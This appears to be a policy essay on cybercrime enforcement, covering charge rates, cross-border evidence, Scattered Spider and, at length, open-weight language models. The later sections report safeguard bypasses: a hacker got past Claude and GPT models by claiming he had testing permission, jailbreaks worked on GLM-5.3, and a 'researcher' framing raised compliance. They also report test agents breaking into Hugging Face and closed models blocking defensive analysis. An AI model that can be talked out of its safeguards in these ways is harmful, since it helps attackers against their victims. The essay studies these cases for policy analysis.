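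Police charged someone in 6.3% of recorded thefts, assaults and other ordinary crimes with a victim, but in only about 0.1% of recorded computer misuse cases. For fraud, including cases that banks and other firms recorded, the rate was about 0.5%.

Most computer misuse cases drop out at each stage. Victims reported about 8% of incidents, the centre referred 4% of those reports, and charges followed in about 3% of the referred cases. More reporting alone wouldn't lead to many more charges, because the centre already screens out nearly every report for lack of a lead. Even among the computer misuse cases that forces investigated and closed that year, about two-thirds ended without a suspect.

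Referrals of fraud doubled in a year, but the Metropolitan Police, which received one very large case, accounted for 89% of the increase. Referrals to all other forces rose by only 14%.

There are no official figures on the verdicts in these cases. The Solicitor General said that 197 offences under the Computer Misuse Act reached a first court hearing in 2024–25 (Parallel Parliament, *Cybercrime*, 2025). That is three times the number of charges in the table, partly because some agencies don't have to send their results to the national centre. Many of the defendants may not be hackers in the usual sense. *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted* (Williamson, 2025) reports that police officers and staff who had misused police databases made up 42% of people convicted of cybercrime in 2024.

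The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) reports that nearly 90% of hacking prosecutions in 2018 ended in conviction, though the chance of prison was only 16%.

Reporting hasn't improved since. The Office for National Statistics estimates 817,000 incidents of computer misuse in the year to June 2026, and Report Fraud recorded 62,241, or just under 8%. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) left out fraud and computer misuse while police moved to the new reporting system, so nobody can yet say whether charges kept up.

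### The American estimate of arrests

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI doesn't publish how many of these complaints led to a charge or conviction, so nobody can make the same table for the United States.

People often cite the claim that fewer than 1% of American cyber incidents lead to an arrest, which comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 report by Third Way, a Washington think-tank. Third Way divided a count of arrests by the number of complaints to the FBI, then about 300,000 a year, and got 0.3%, or roughly 900 arrests. It then adjusted for unreported crimes and got about 0.05%, which implies that only one victim in six files a complaint.

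The estimate is eight years old and was never precise. Most complaints to the FBI concern fraud, not hacking, and one arrest can resolve thousands of them. Complaints have more than tripled since, so police would need about 3,000 arrests a year to keep the rate at 0.3%. The British figures suggest the true rate is still very low.

### Requests for evidence held abroad

More than two-thirds of British fraud cases have an international element, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). If a detective in Leeds needs emails from a company in California, the request traditionally goes to the Home Office, then to the US Justice Department, then to a federal prosecutor, who asks a judge to order the company to produce them. The emails come back the same way. Lawyers at any stage can return the request if it lacks a detail that American law requires. In 2013 a panel appointed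 by President Obama found that such requests took about ten months on average. Many companies delete their connection logs much sooner.

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, was the first serious attempt to speed up getting evidence from abroad. About 80 countries have joined. Each has to outlaw the same basic offences, such as hacking and computer fraud, so that a country can't easily refuse help because the conduct is legal there. Each also has to keep a contact point open day and night, and be able to act quickly when another member asks it to preserve data for at least 60 days. This stops a company from deleting the evidence, but police usually still have to make a formal request before they can read it.

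Newer arrangements bypass the government offices that relay requests between countries. Since October 2022, an agreement between Britain and the United States has let British authorities send orders directly to American companies. According to the Justice Department, they made more than 20,000 requests in the first two years, almost all to intercept communications live.

The EU's e-Evidence rules, which have applied since 18 August 2026, work similarly. A judge or prosecutor in one member country can send an order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. The company has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses without good reason. Prosecutors can order the release of a customer's name and address themselves but need a judge's approval for messages. The crime must usually carry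 a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for some computer crimes.

Rights groups objected that the company, which has ten days and knows nothing about the case, becomes the main check on a bad order. For messages, the authorities must usually also notify the country where the company is, and that country can object. They don't have to notify it if the crime took place in their own country and the suspect lives there. The rules don't require companies to decrypt anything. American law generally forbids American companies from giving message content directly to foreign governments that have no agreement like Britain's.

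Criminals can abuse fast procedures too. Companies often give police data without a court order if someone's life seems to be in danger. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) describes hackers who took over police email accounts and sent fake emergency requests for people's personal data.

### The UN convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024, after a campaign that Russia began. More than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. The convention takes effect 90 days after 40 countries ratify it.

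The UN Convention against Cybercrime could reach many countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Its members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others object that each government decides which crimes carry such sentences. In some countries, these crimes include criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. The groups also say that the convention leaves privacy safeguards largely to national law and doesn't protect security researchers who break into systems to find flaws.

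Supporters point out that a country may refuse a request for data if the conduct isn't a crime there, or if it suspects political or religious persecution. That should protect people whose data is in a democracy with careful officials, but it doesn't help a dissident whose data is in a country as repressive as the one asking for it.

The convention is also unlikely to bring ransomware leaders to trial, because Russia can sign it and still refuse to extradite its citizens.

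### Staff, backlogs and private firms

In 2022 a House of Commons committee found that fraud made up about 40% of reported crime in England and Wales but received 2% of police funding. The same year, the police inspectorate found more than 25,000 phones, computers and other devices waiting for examination. Such delays also affect ordinary cases, since a suspect's phone may contain the main evidence of a rape or a drug deal.

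American complaints about staffing are similar but harder to verify. When Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, asked Congress for a larger budget in 2023, he said Chinese hackers would outnumber his cyber staff by at least 50 to one even if the staff worked only on Chinese hacking.

The British fraud strategy provides more than £250 million over three years, or about £83 million a year, to fight a crime that the government says costs £14.4 billion a year. The funding includes £31 million for an Online Crime Centre, where police and intelligence agencies work with banks, phone companies and technology firms to block calls, freeze accounts and take down websites. The centre is a sensible use of a small budget because a bank can freeze an account within minutes, while a foreign suspect may never face trial.

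Relying on private firms also carries risks. In June 2019 ransomware hit Eurofins, which did about half of the forensic work that British police sent to outside laboratories. Police suspended their work with the company for weeks, and a backlog of about 20,000 samples built up, which reduced their capacity to investigate other crimes. Firms can also choose which cases to help with, and they may prefer those that bring them publicity or protect their own customers.

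### The plan to enlarge Europol

Europol, the EU's police agency, collects and analyses information for national forces but can't arrest anyone. On 24 June 2026, the European Commission proposed to expand it. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*, reports that the Commission wants to double its staff and give it roughly €3 billion over the next budget period. Europol would do more to support joint investigations and work more closely with companies and countries outside the EU. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree.

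The plan's critics mainly worry about data. Under current rules, Europol can generally store personal data only if there is some indication that the data is relevant to its work. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) argues that the plan would let the agency collect data on people with no link to an investigation and decide afterwards whether it was useful. The proposal calls some existing safeguards "administrative burdens".

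Europol's record strengthens the objection. In January 2022 the EU's data protection supervisor ordered the agency to delete data on people with no established link to crime, but within months EU lawmakers had changed the rules so that Europol could keep much of that data. In May 2026 former officials told journalists that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main network, beyond the reach of data protection rules.

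The extra staff are easier to defend than the wider powers. Police in many countries need to search the same seized booter databases, and a central team can do that once for all of them. But the team doesn't need data on people with no connection to a case, and the agency reportedly ignored its present limits, which is a good reason not to loosen them.

### What AI has added so far

Police are using AI mainly to get through large amounts of material. In 2024, Avon and Somerset Police in England tested a tool called Söze on the evidence from 27 complex cases. It finished in 30 hours, and police estimated that a person would have needed up to 81 years. The comparison overstates the time saved, because no detective reads every file on every seized device, and it doesn't measure how much important evidence the tool missed.

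In the best-designed study, a randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, software that drafted reports from body-camera recordings didn't make officers faster at writing them. The trial is from 2024, and AI models have improved a lot since, so a new trial might well find a benefit.

Mistakes can take up more time than the software saves. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had put a football match that never took place into an intelligence report. The force had used the report to support banning visiting fans from a different match.

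That month, the British government promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing. Nobody has yet published evidence that AI has raised the number of online crimes police solve. AI could help most where many small reports involve the same offender, because software can search hundreds of thousands of reports for a shared bank account or phone number. But it can't make a foreign government answer a request, and courts will still need a person to vouch for the evidence.

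### Scattered Spider from attack to sentence

Scattered Spider is a loose group of young English-speaking hackers who trick companies' staff into giving them access, often by phoning the IT help desk and posing as an employee. Its known members lived in Britain and the United States, so police could reach them.

In the summer of 2022 the group sent text messages that led employees to fake login pages, and stole data from more than 130 organisations. In September 2023 it attacked the casino companies MGM and Caesars. A year later two members broke into the network of Transport for London (TfL) and accessed the details of about seven million customers. Teknisk Ukeblad's *To briter dømt for ett av Storbritannias største datainnbrudd noensinne* puts the cost of that breach at about £25 million.

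| Defendant | Attack | First arrest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noah Urban, Florida | Text messages, summer 2022 | January 2024 | Ten years in prison, August 2025 |
| Tyler Buchanan, Scotland | Text messages, summer 2022 | June 2024, in Spain | Guilty plea, April 2026 |
| Owen Flowers, England | TfL, September 2024 | September 2024 | Five and a half years, July 2026 |
| Thalha Jubair, England | TfL, September 2024 | 2025 | Five and a half years, July 2026 |

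Counting from August 2022, Urban's sentence took 36 months and Buchanan's plea 44. The TfL case took 22 months from attack to sentence.

Buchanan's case took longer partly because it involved three countries. Spanish police arrested him at Palma airport as he was about to fly to Italy, according to The Record's *British hacker tied to Scattered Spider campaign pleads guilty in $8M scheme*. Spain took ten months to extradite him to the United States, and another year passed before he admitted helping to steal at least $8 million in cryptocurrency. Other cases have been slower still. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom American prosecutors charged over GameOver Zeus in 2014, is still free twelve years later.

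The TfL case shows that delay can also happen within one country. Police arrested Flowers, then 17, within days of the attack and released him on bail, but prosecutors didn't charge him until September 2025. He and Jubair pleaded guilty the following June, on the first day of a trial expected to last six weeks. The National Crime Agency describes the case as only the second British prosecution of its kind. It relied on the most serious offence in the Computer Misuse Act, an offence Parliament added in 2015.

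The attacks continued after police arrested Urban, Buchanan and Flowers. In April 2025, hackers linked to the group attacked Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, which expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Krebs (2025) reported in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* that police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 that July over the attacks on Marks & Spencer and two other retailers. Krebs's sources said that Flowers and Jubair were among the four, but neither man's conviction covers those attacks.

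Jubair also faces charges in the United States, where prosecutors in New Jersey allege that he and others broke into computer networks 120 times between May 2022 and September 2025, and that victims paid at least $115 million in ransoms. If that is right, the group continued its attacks for more than a year and a half after the first of these arrests.

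## Open-weight language models: what police could act on

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes text and computer code on request. When someone uses ChatGPT to plan a crime, its developer, OpenAI, has records that police can ask for. If the offender instead runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no company has such records.

### What a hosted model gives investigators

A company that runs a model on its own servers usually has a customer's email address, payment details and internet address, and often recent conversations. Police can ask the company to keep these records and then get a court order to read them. On 1 January 2025 a soldier blew up the Tesla Cybertruck he was in outside a Las Vegas hotel. Within a week police announced that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives.

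The company can also act without the police. It can scan conversations for signs of misuse, close an account, look for other accounts doing the same thing and change the model for every user at once. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Anthropic closed the hacker's accounts and warned the authorities.

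A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Taking the files off the internet doesn't help much. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, gives the example of Mistral, a French company that released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to seize.

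Police can still search the suspect's computer. Many programs for running models save conversations on the disk, so a seized laptop may contain much the same record as a company's server, unless the owner has deleted or encrypted it. But police have to identify the suspect first. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) adds that it's hard to trace an attack to a particular open model. This is a limited obstacle, because a fraud or hacking conviction seldom depends on which software the offender used.

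Many people who use open models pay a company to run them rather than running them at home, and that company can have accounts and logs just as OpenAI does. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. That is twice what OpenAI handled for outside software developers at the end of March. Who owns the computer therefore matters more to an investigator than whether the weights are public, though some of these companies promise customers not to keep their conversations.

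### How capable open models are in late 2026

Most of the best open models come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that a closed model had reached the same score on a general index 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

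Open models trail by somewhat more in hacking. In July AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Anthropic's on three simulated company networks. Anthropic released its model in June, and Moonshot published its weights in November, about five months later. These comparisons leave out models that the leading companies haven't released, so the gap to the best existing models is probably larger.

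Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. It has about three trillion parameters, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Even compressed to four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, which would require about 47 top gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on one card.

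People who want to run the most capable open models will therefore usually rent computers, so police will again have a company to approach. This helps less with crimes that need only a small model, such as writing fraudulent messages, and it may help less over time because small models keep improving.

Running costs are already low. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But the DeepSeek model did not get as far into the network as the others.

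### Confirmed crimes

The clearest confirmed attack using an open language model was probably espionage. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware in emails to government offices. The malware used Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, to write the commands for collecting files. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware sent its requests to Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files and also runs some models for users, rather than carrying its own copy of the model. Hugging Face could therefore have refused service, even in this case.

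The best-documented crimes involve closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of the rules and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Researchers at OALABS identified him from his mistakes. On a hacked server he was using for the attacks, he had edited his CV, which gave his full name and showed that he lived in Addis Ababa.

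In that case, neither company's logs led to the hacker. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers. With that model, he would still have left his CV on the server.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use the internet, keeps a list of plots and attacks in which AI served as an assistant. By July 2026, the list included more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't show how many of the tools were open models, or whether the attackers could have managed without them.

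Confirmed cases probably understate the use of open models. Anthropic discovered the extortion case because it could read the hacker's conversations, and a developer can't do that when its model runs on someone's home computer.

### Forum talk

Some criminals and extremists say they use models without safeguards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used one to research a bombing in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got advice on avoiding a model's restrictions. Neither account shows that a crime followed. People on such forums boast, and some may be undercover officers or researchers.

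A researcher's prototype can also be mistaken for a crime. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to use a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Researchers at New York University then explained that the program was their own laboratory experiment.

### Tests of what the models can do

Tests show what an offender could do, though not whether anyone has done it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions. In the most serious attack, a user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. The computing cost about $1,000.

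*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of tests, but never worked on protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have a reason to stress the difference. But a US government testing centre also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking.

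Tech Against Terrorism published a broader test in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open, to requests for help with 26 kinds of terrorist activity. Each request came in three versions, one stating a harmful purpose, one a research purpose and one no purpose. The graders compared the answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web.

About a third of the answers gave real help beyond a web search. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they gave a warning and then answered. When the user claimed to be a researcher, the share of requests they answered rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same. Two open models with their safeguards removed answered 89% and 100% of requests.

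The two safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open. The test included only four closed models, so it is weak evidence about open and closed models in general. The results for individual models are also rough. Each model gave about 92 answers across 78 combinations of topic and stated purpose, so most combinations have only one answer. Nobody checked whether a real attacker could have used the help. But the testers asked each question only once, even after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more help.

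*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, assumes that no such attack has happened yet. That is consistent with the cases above, in which AI helped with attacks of a familiar kind and scale.

### Where the authorities could act

| Point of control | Who could act | Main law or rule | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | European Commission, export authorities | EU AI Act, export controls | PGP |
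| Sites hosting weights | The site, regulators | The site's own policy, EU Digital Services Act | HackForums' booter section |
| Companies renting computers or running models | The company, police | Warrants, e-Evidence orders | KimWolf's rented server |
| Sellers of criminal AI services | Police, companies that sue | Offences of supplying tools for fraud or hacking | Booters |
| Payments | Card companies, exchanges, finance ministries | Money-laundering rules, sanctions | PayPal's ban on booters |
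| Final offence | Police | Fraud, hacking and terrorism law | Deepfake fraud |

### Developers and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives a government more power over developers than any earlier law in this field. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document how their models work. Those that publish the weights under a free licence are exempt from much of this, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

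De Gregorio worried in 2025 that "free and open-source" was too vague, and that either most open-weight models would lose the exemption or risky ones would escape scrutiny. The Act's text settles part of this by requiring the weights and information about the model's design and use, but not the training data, to be public. Most open-weight models can therefore qualify if their licence is free enough. The worry about risky models applies mainly to those just below the threshold.

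Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers work best before release. A withdrawal order can't delete copies that people have already downloaded, just as convicting Phil Zimmermann couldn't have recalled PGP. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's code of practice acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and puts more weight on safeguards beforehand. A Chinese company with no business in Europe might also ignore a fine.

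The Act does little about people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing safeguards takes far less than that.

American law grants no comparable power. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Licences that forbid misuse are no substitute because they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

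China may do more, because it is home to most of the leading open developers. ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the government has drafted rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. It's unclear how the draft would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both.

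Moonshot says it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and aims not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model still matched Anthropic's June model in AISI's test. Moonshot arguably kept to that aim, since Anthropic's model had already reached that level. But general coding skill seems to be enough for a good deal of hacking, so a developer can't easily remove a model's hacking ability without also weakening its coding.

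### Hosting sites and computing companies

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards in July 2026. Michigan Public reports about 600 of the most common type in 2024. The site's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for attacks, but it left others with similar descriptions and didn't tell Stokel-Walker why.

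The hosting site's own policy matters most because few laws prohibit an unrestricted language model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to deal with reports of illegal content, which doesn't help if the model is legal. Britain's new offence covers only tools for generating child abuse images. A legislature could write a similar offence for models built for hacking, but it would have to protect security researchers, who use the same models to find flaws.

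Removing these models might reduce misuse for a while, as closing HackForums' booter section did. The effect could be smaller, because HackForums customers relied on someone to sell them attacks, while a removed model becomes available again as soon as one person re-uploads it.

Companies that run models for customers are a better source of evidence. A European prosecutor can send such a company an order under the EU's e-Evidence rules, and American police can get a warrant. A firm that only rents out computers usually knows who pays but not what the customer types. It can still help, as the hosting company Lumen did in the KimWolf case.

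Few governments make cloud companies check who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. Criminals could also avoid such checks by using stolen accounts or companies in countries that don't require them.

### Sellers, payments and the final offence

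Criminals have sold access to language models since at least 2023. One of the first services, WormGPT, used an open model called GPT-J. WormGPT's creator closed it in August 2023, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified him. De Gregorio mentions a later product, Xanthorox, which sellers offered on criminal forums in early 2025. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, describes more respectable-looking services that advertise unrestricted models, keep no logs and accept cryptocurrency.

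British police already have suitable laws. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply software made for fraud, with a maximum sentence of ten years, and the Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence for hacking tools. In 2023 a judge sentenced the man behind iSpoof, a website that let fraudsters disguise their phone numbers, to more than 13 years. Prosecutors had charged him with supplying articles for use in fraud, among other offences. A seller who advertises "creative freedom" is harder to convict, because prosecutors have to prove what the seller knew or intended.

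Companies can sue as well. In December 2024 Microsoft brought a case in Virginia against people who had used stolen customer accounts to sell access to its AI services. The court let it seize a website central to the scheme, much as a court in the same state had let it disable Waledac's domains in 2010. Microsoft could do this because the sellers were abusing its own service. A developer whose model anyone may legally download would have a weaker claim.

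Payment companies can make such a service harder to run, as PayPal did with booters, but payment controls don't affect people who download a free model and run it themselves.

The final offence is the only point at which police can act against every offender, because ordinary criminal law applies whatever software the offender used, as it did to deepfake fraud. In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist can itself be a crime, so instructions saved from a chat might be enough for a charge.

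Waiting until the crime happens is acceptable for a small fraud but not for a bombing, so police also depend on tracking the physical things an attacker needs. EU law requires shops to report suspicious purchases of chemicals that can be made into explosives. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, suggests stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders for the same reason.

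### A lone fraudster and a subscription service

Suppose a man in Leeds runs a small model on his gaming computer, uses it to write to victims and defrauds five people a month. He has no account with an AI company and pays nobody for the model, so police can find him only through the fraud itself, for example from a bank account or phone number. England and Wales had about one charge for every 760 frauds in 2024–25. At that rate, his 60 frauds a year would lead to a charge about once every 13 years.

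Suppose someone sells the same capability on a website for £40 a month, and each of its 2,000 subscribers also defrauds five people a month, or 10,000 in all. The seller needs a domain, rented servers and a way to collect £80,000 a month. Police who arrest one subscriber may find the site in his browser history. If they seize its database, they have leads on the other 1,999.

If closing the site stops half of its subscribers for a month, police prevent 5,000 frauds. They would have to arrest 84 people like the man in Leeds, and stop each of them for a year, to prevent as many.

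The assumption that half of the subscribers would stop is weak. A booter's customers can't easily build their own attack servers, but a subscriber who loses this site might download the model. The Strategist says that even people without technical skills can now set up an unrestricted model in minutes. If only a tenth of the subscribers stopped for a month, police would prevent 1,000 frauds. The customer database would be just as useful, though, and subscribers who had already moved to a local model would still be in it.

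### Whether developers should publish the most capable models

Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only after tests show that the risks are manageable, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Each developer currently decides for itself. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than others already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

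The main difficulty with restricting release is that one developer who refuses to take part can defeat it. But a delay can be valuable even if someone else eventually publishes an equally capable model. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Flaws must still be fixed on everyone's computer after they are found, however, and the Firefox experiment shows how quickly an attacker could exploit them before then.

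Uren considers it "an unwinnable battle" to keep dangerous models from criminals, and wants governments to concentrate on better security. The hacker in Addis Ababa is good evidence for his view, because the safeguards of two leading closed models hardly slowed him down. Better security would also help against criminals who don't use AI. But it protects computers better than it protects people, because a company's software update can fix a flaw but can't stop a pensioner from believing a fraudster. Uren also gives too little weight to hardware, since the most capable open models still need more computing power than most criminals own.

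In a July 2024 report, NTIA recommended judging an open model only by the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. Information that anyone can find with a search engine would therefore not count against the model. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out, and advised the government to monitor the risks.

Comparing a new model's abilities with those of existing models has two problems. First, the baseline rises with every release. If each model is 5% more dangerous than the one before, none looks like a big step, but after ten releases the danger has grown by 63%. Second, the comparison leaves out the loss of evidence. An open model that is exactly as capable as a closed one still adds to the risk, because police can't get records of its use from a company.

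Other people emphasise what the public would lose. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without an internet connection. It also reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The speech and cassava models are a strong argument against a general ban, but a much weaker one for publishing every model with advanced hacking skills, because they don't need those skills.

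A better example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Uren (2026) explains in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Closed developers could meet some of this need by giving trusted defenders access in advance, but a small firm attacked at the weekend may not be on anyone's list, and it may not want to send its secrets to another company anyway.
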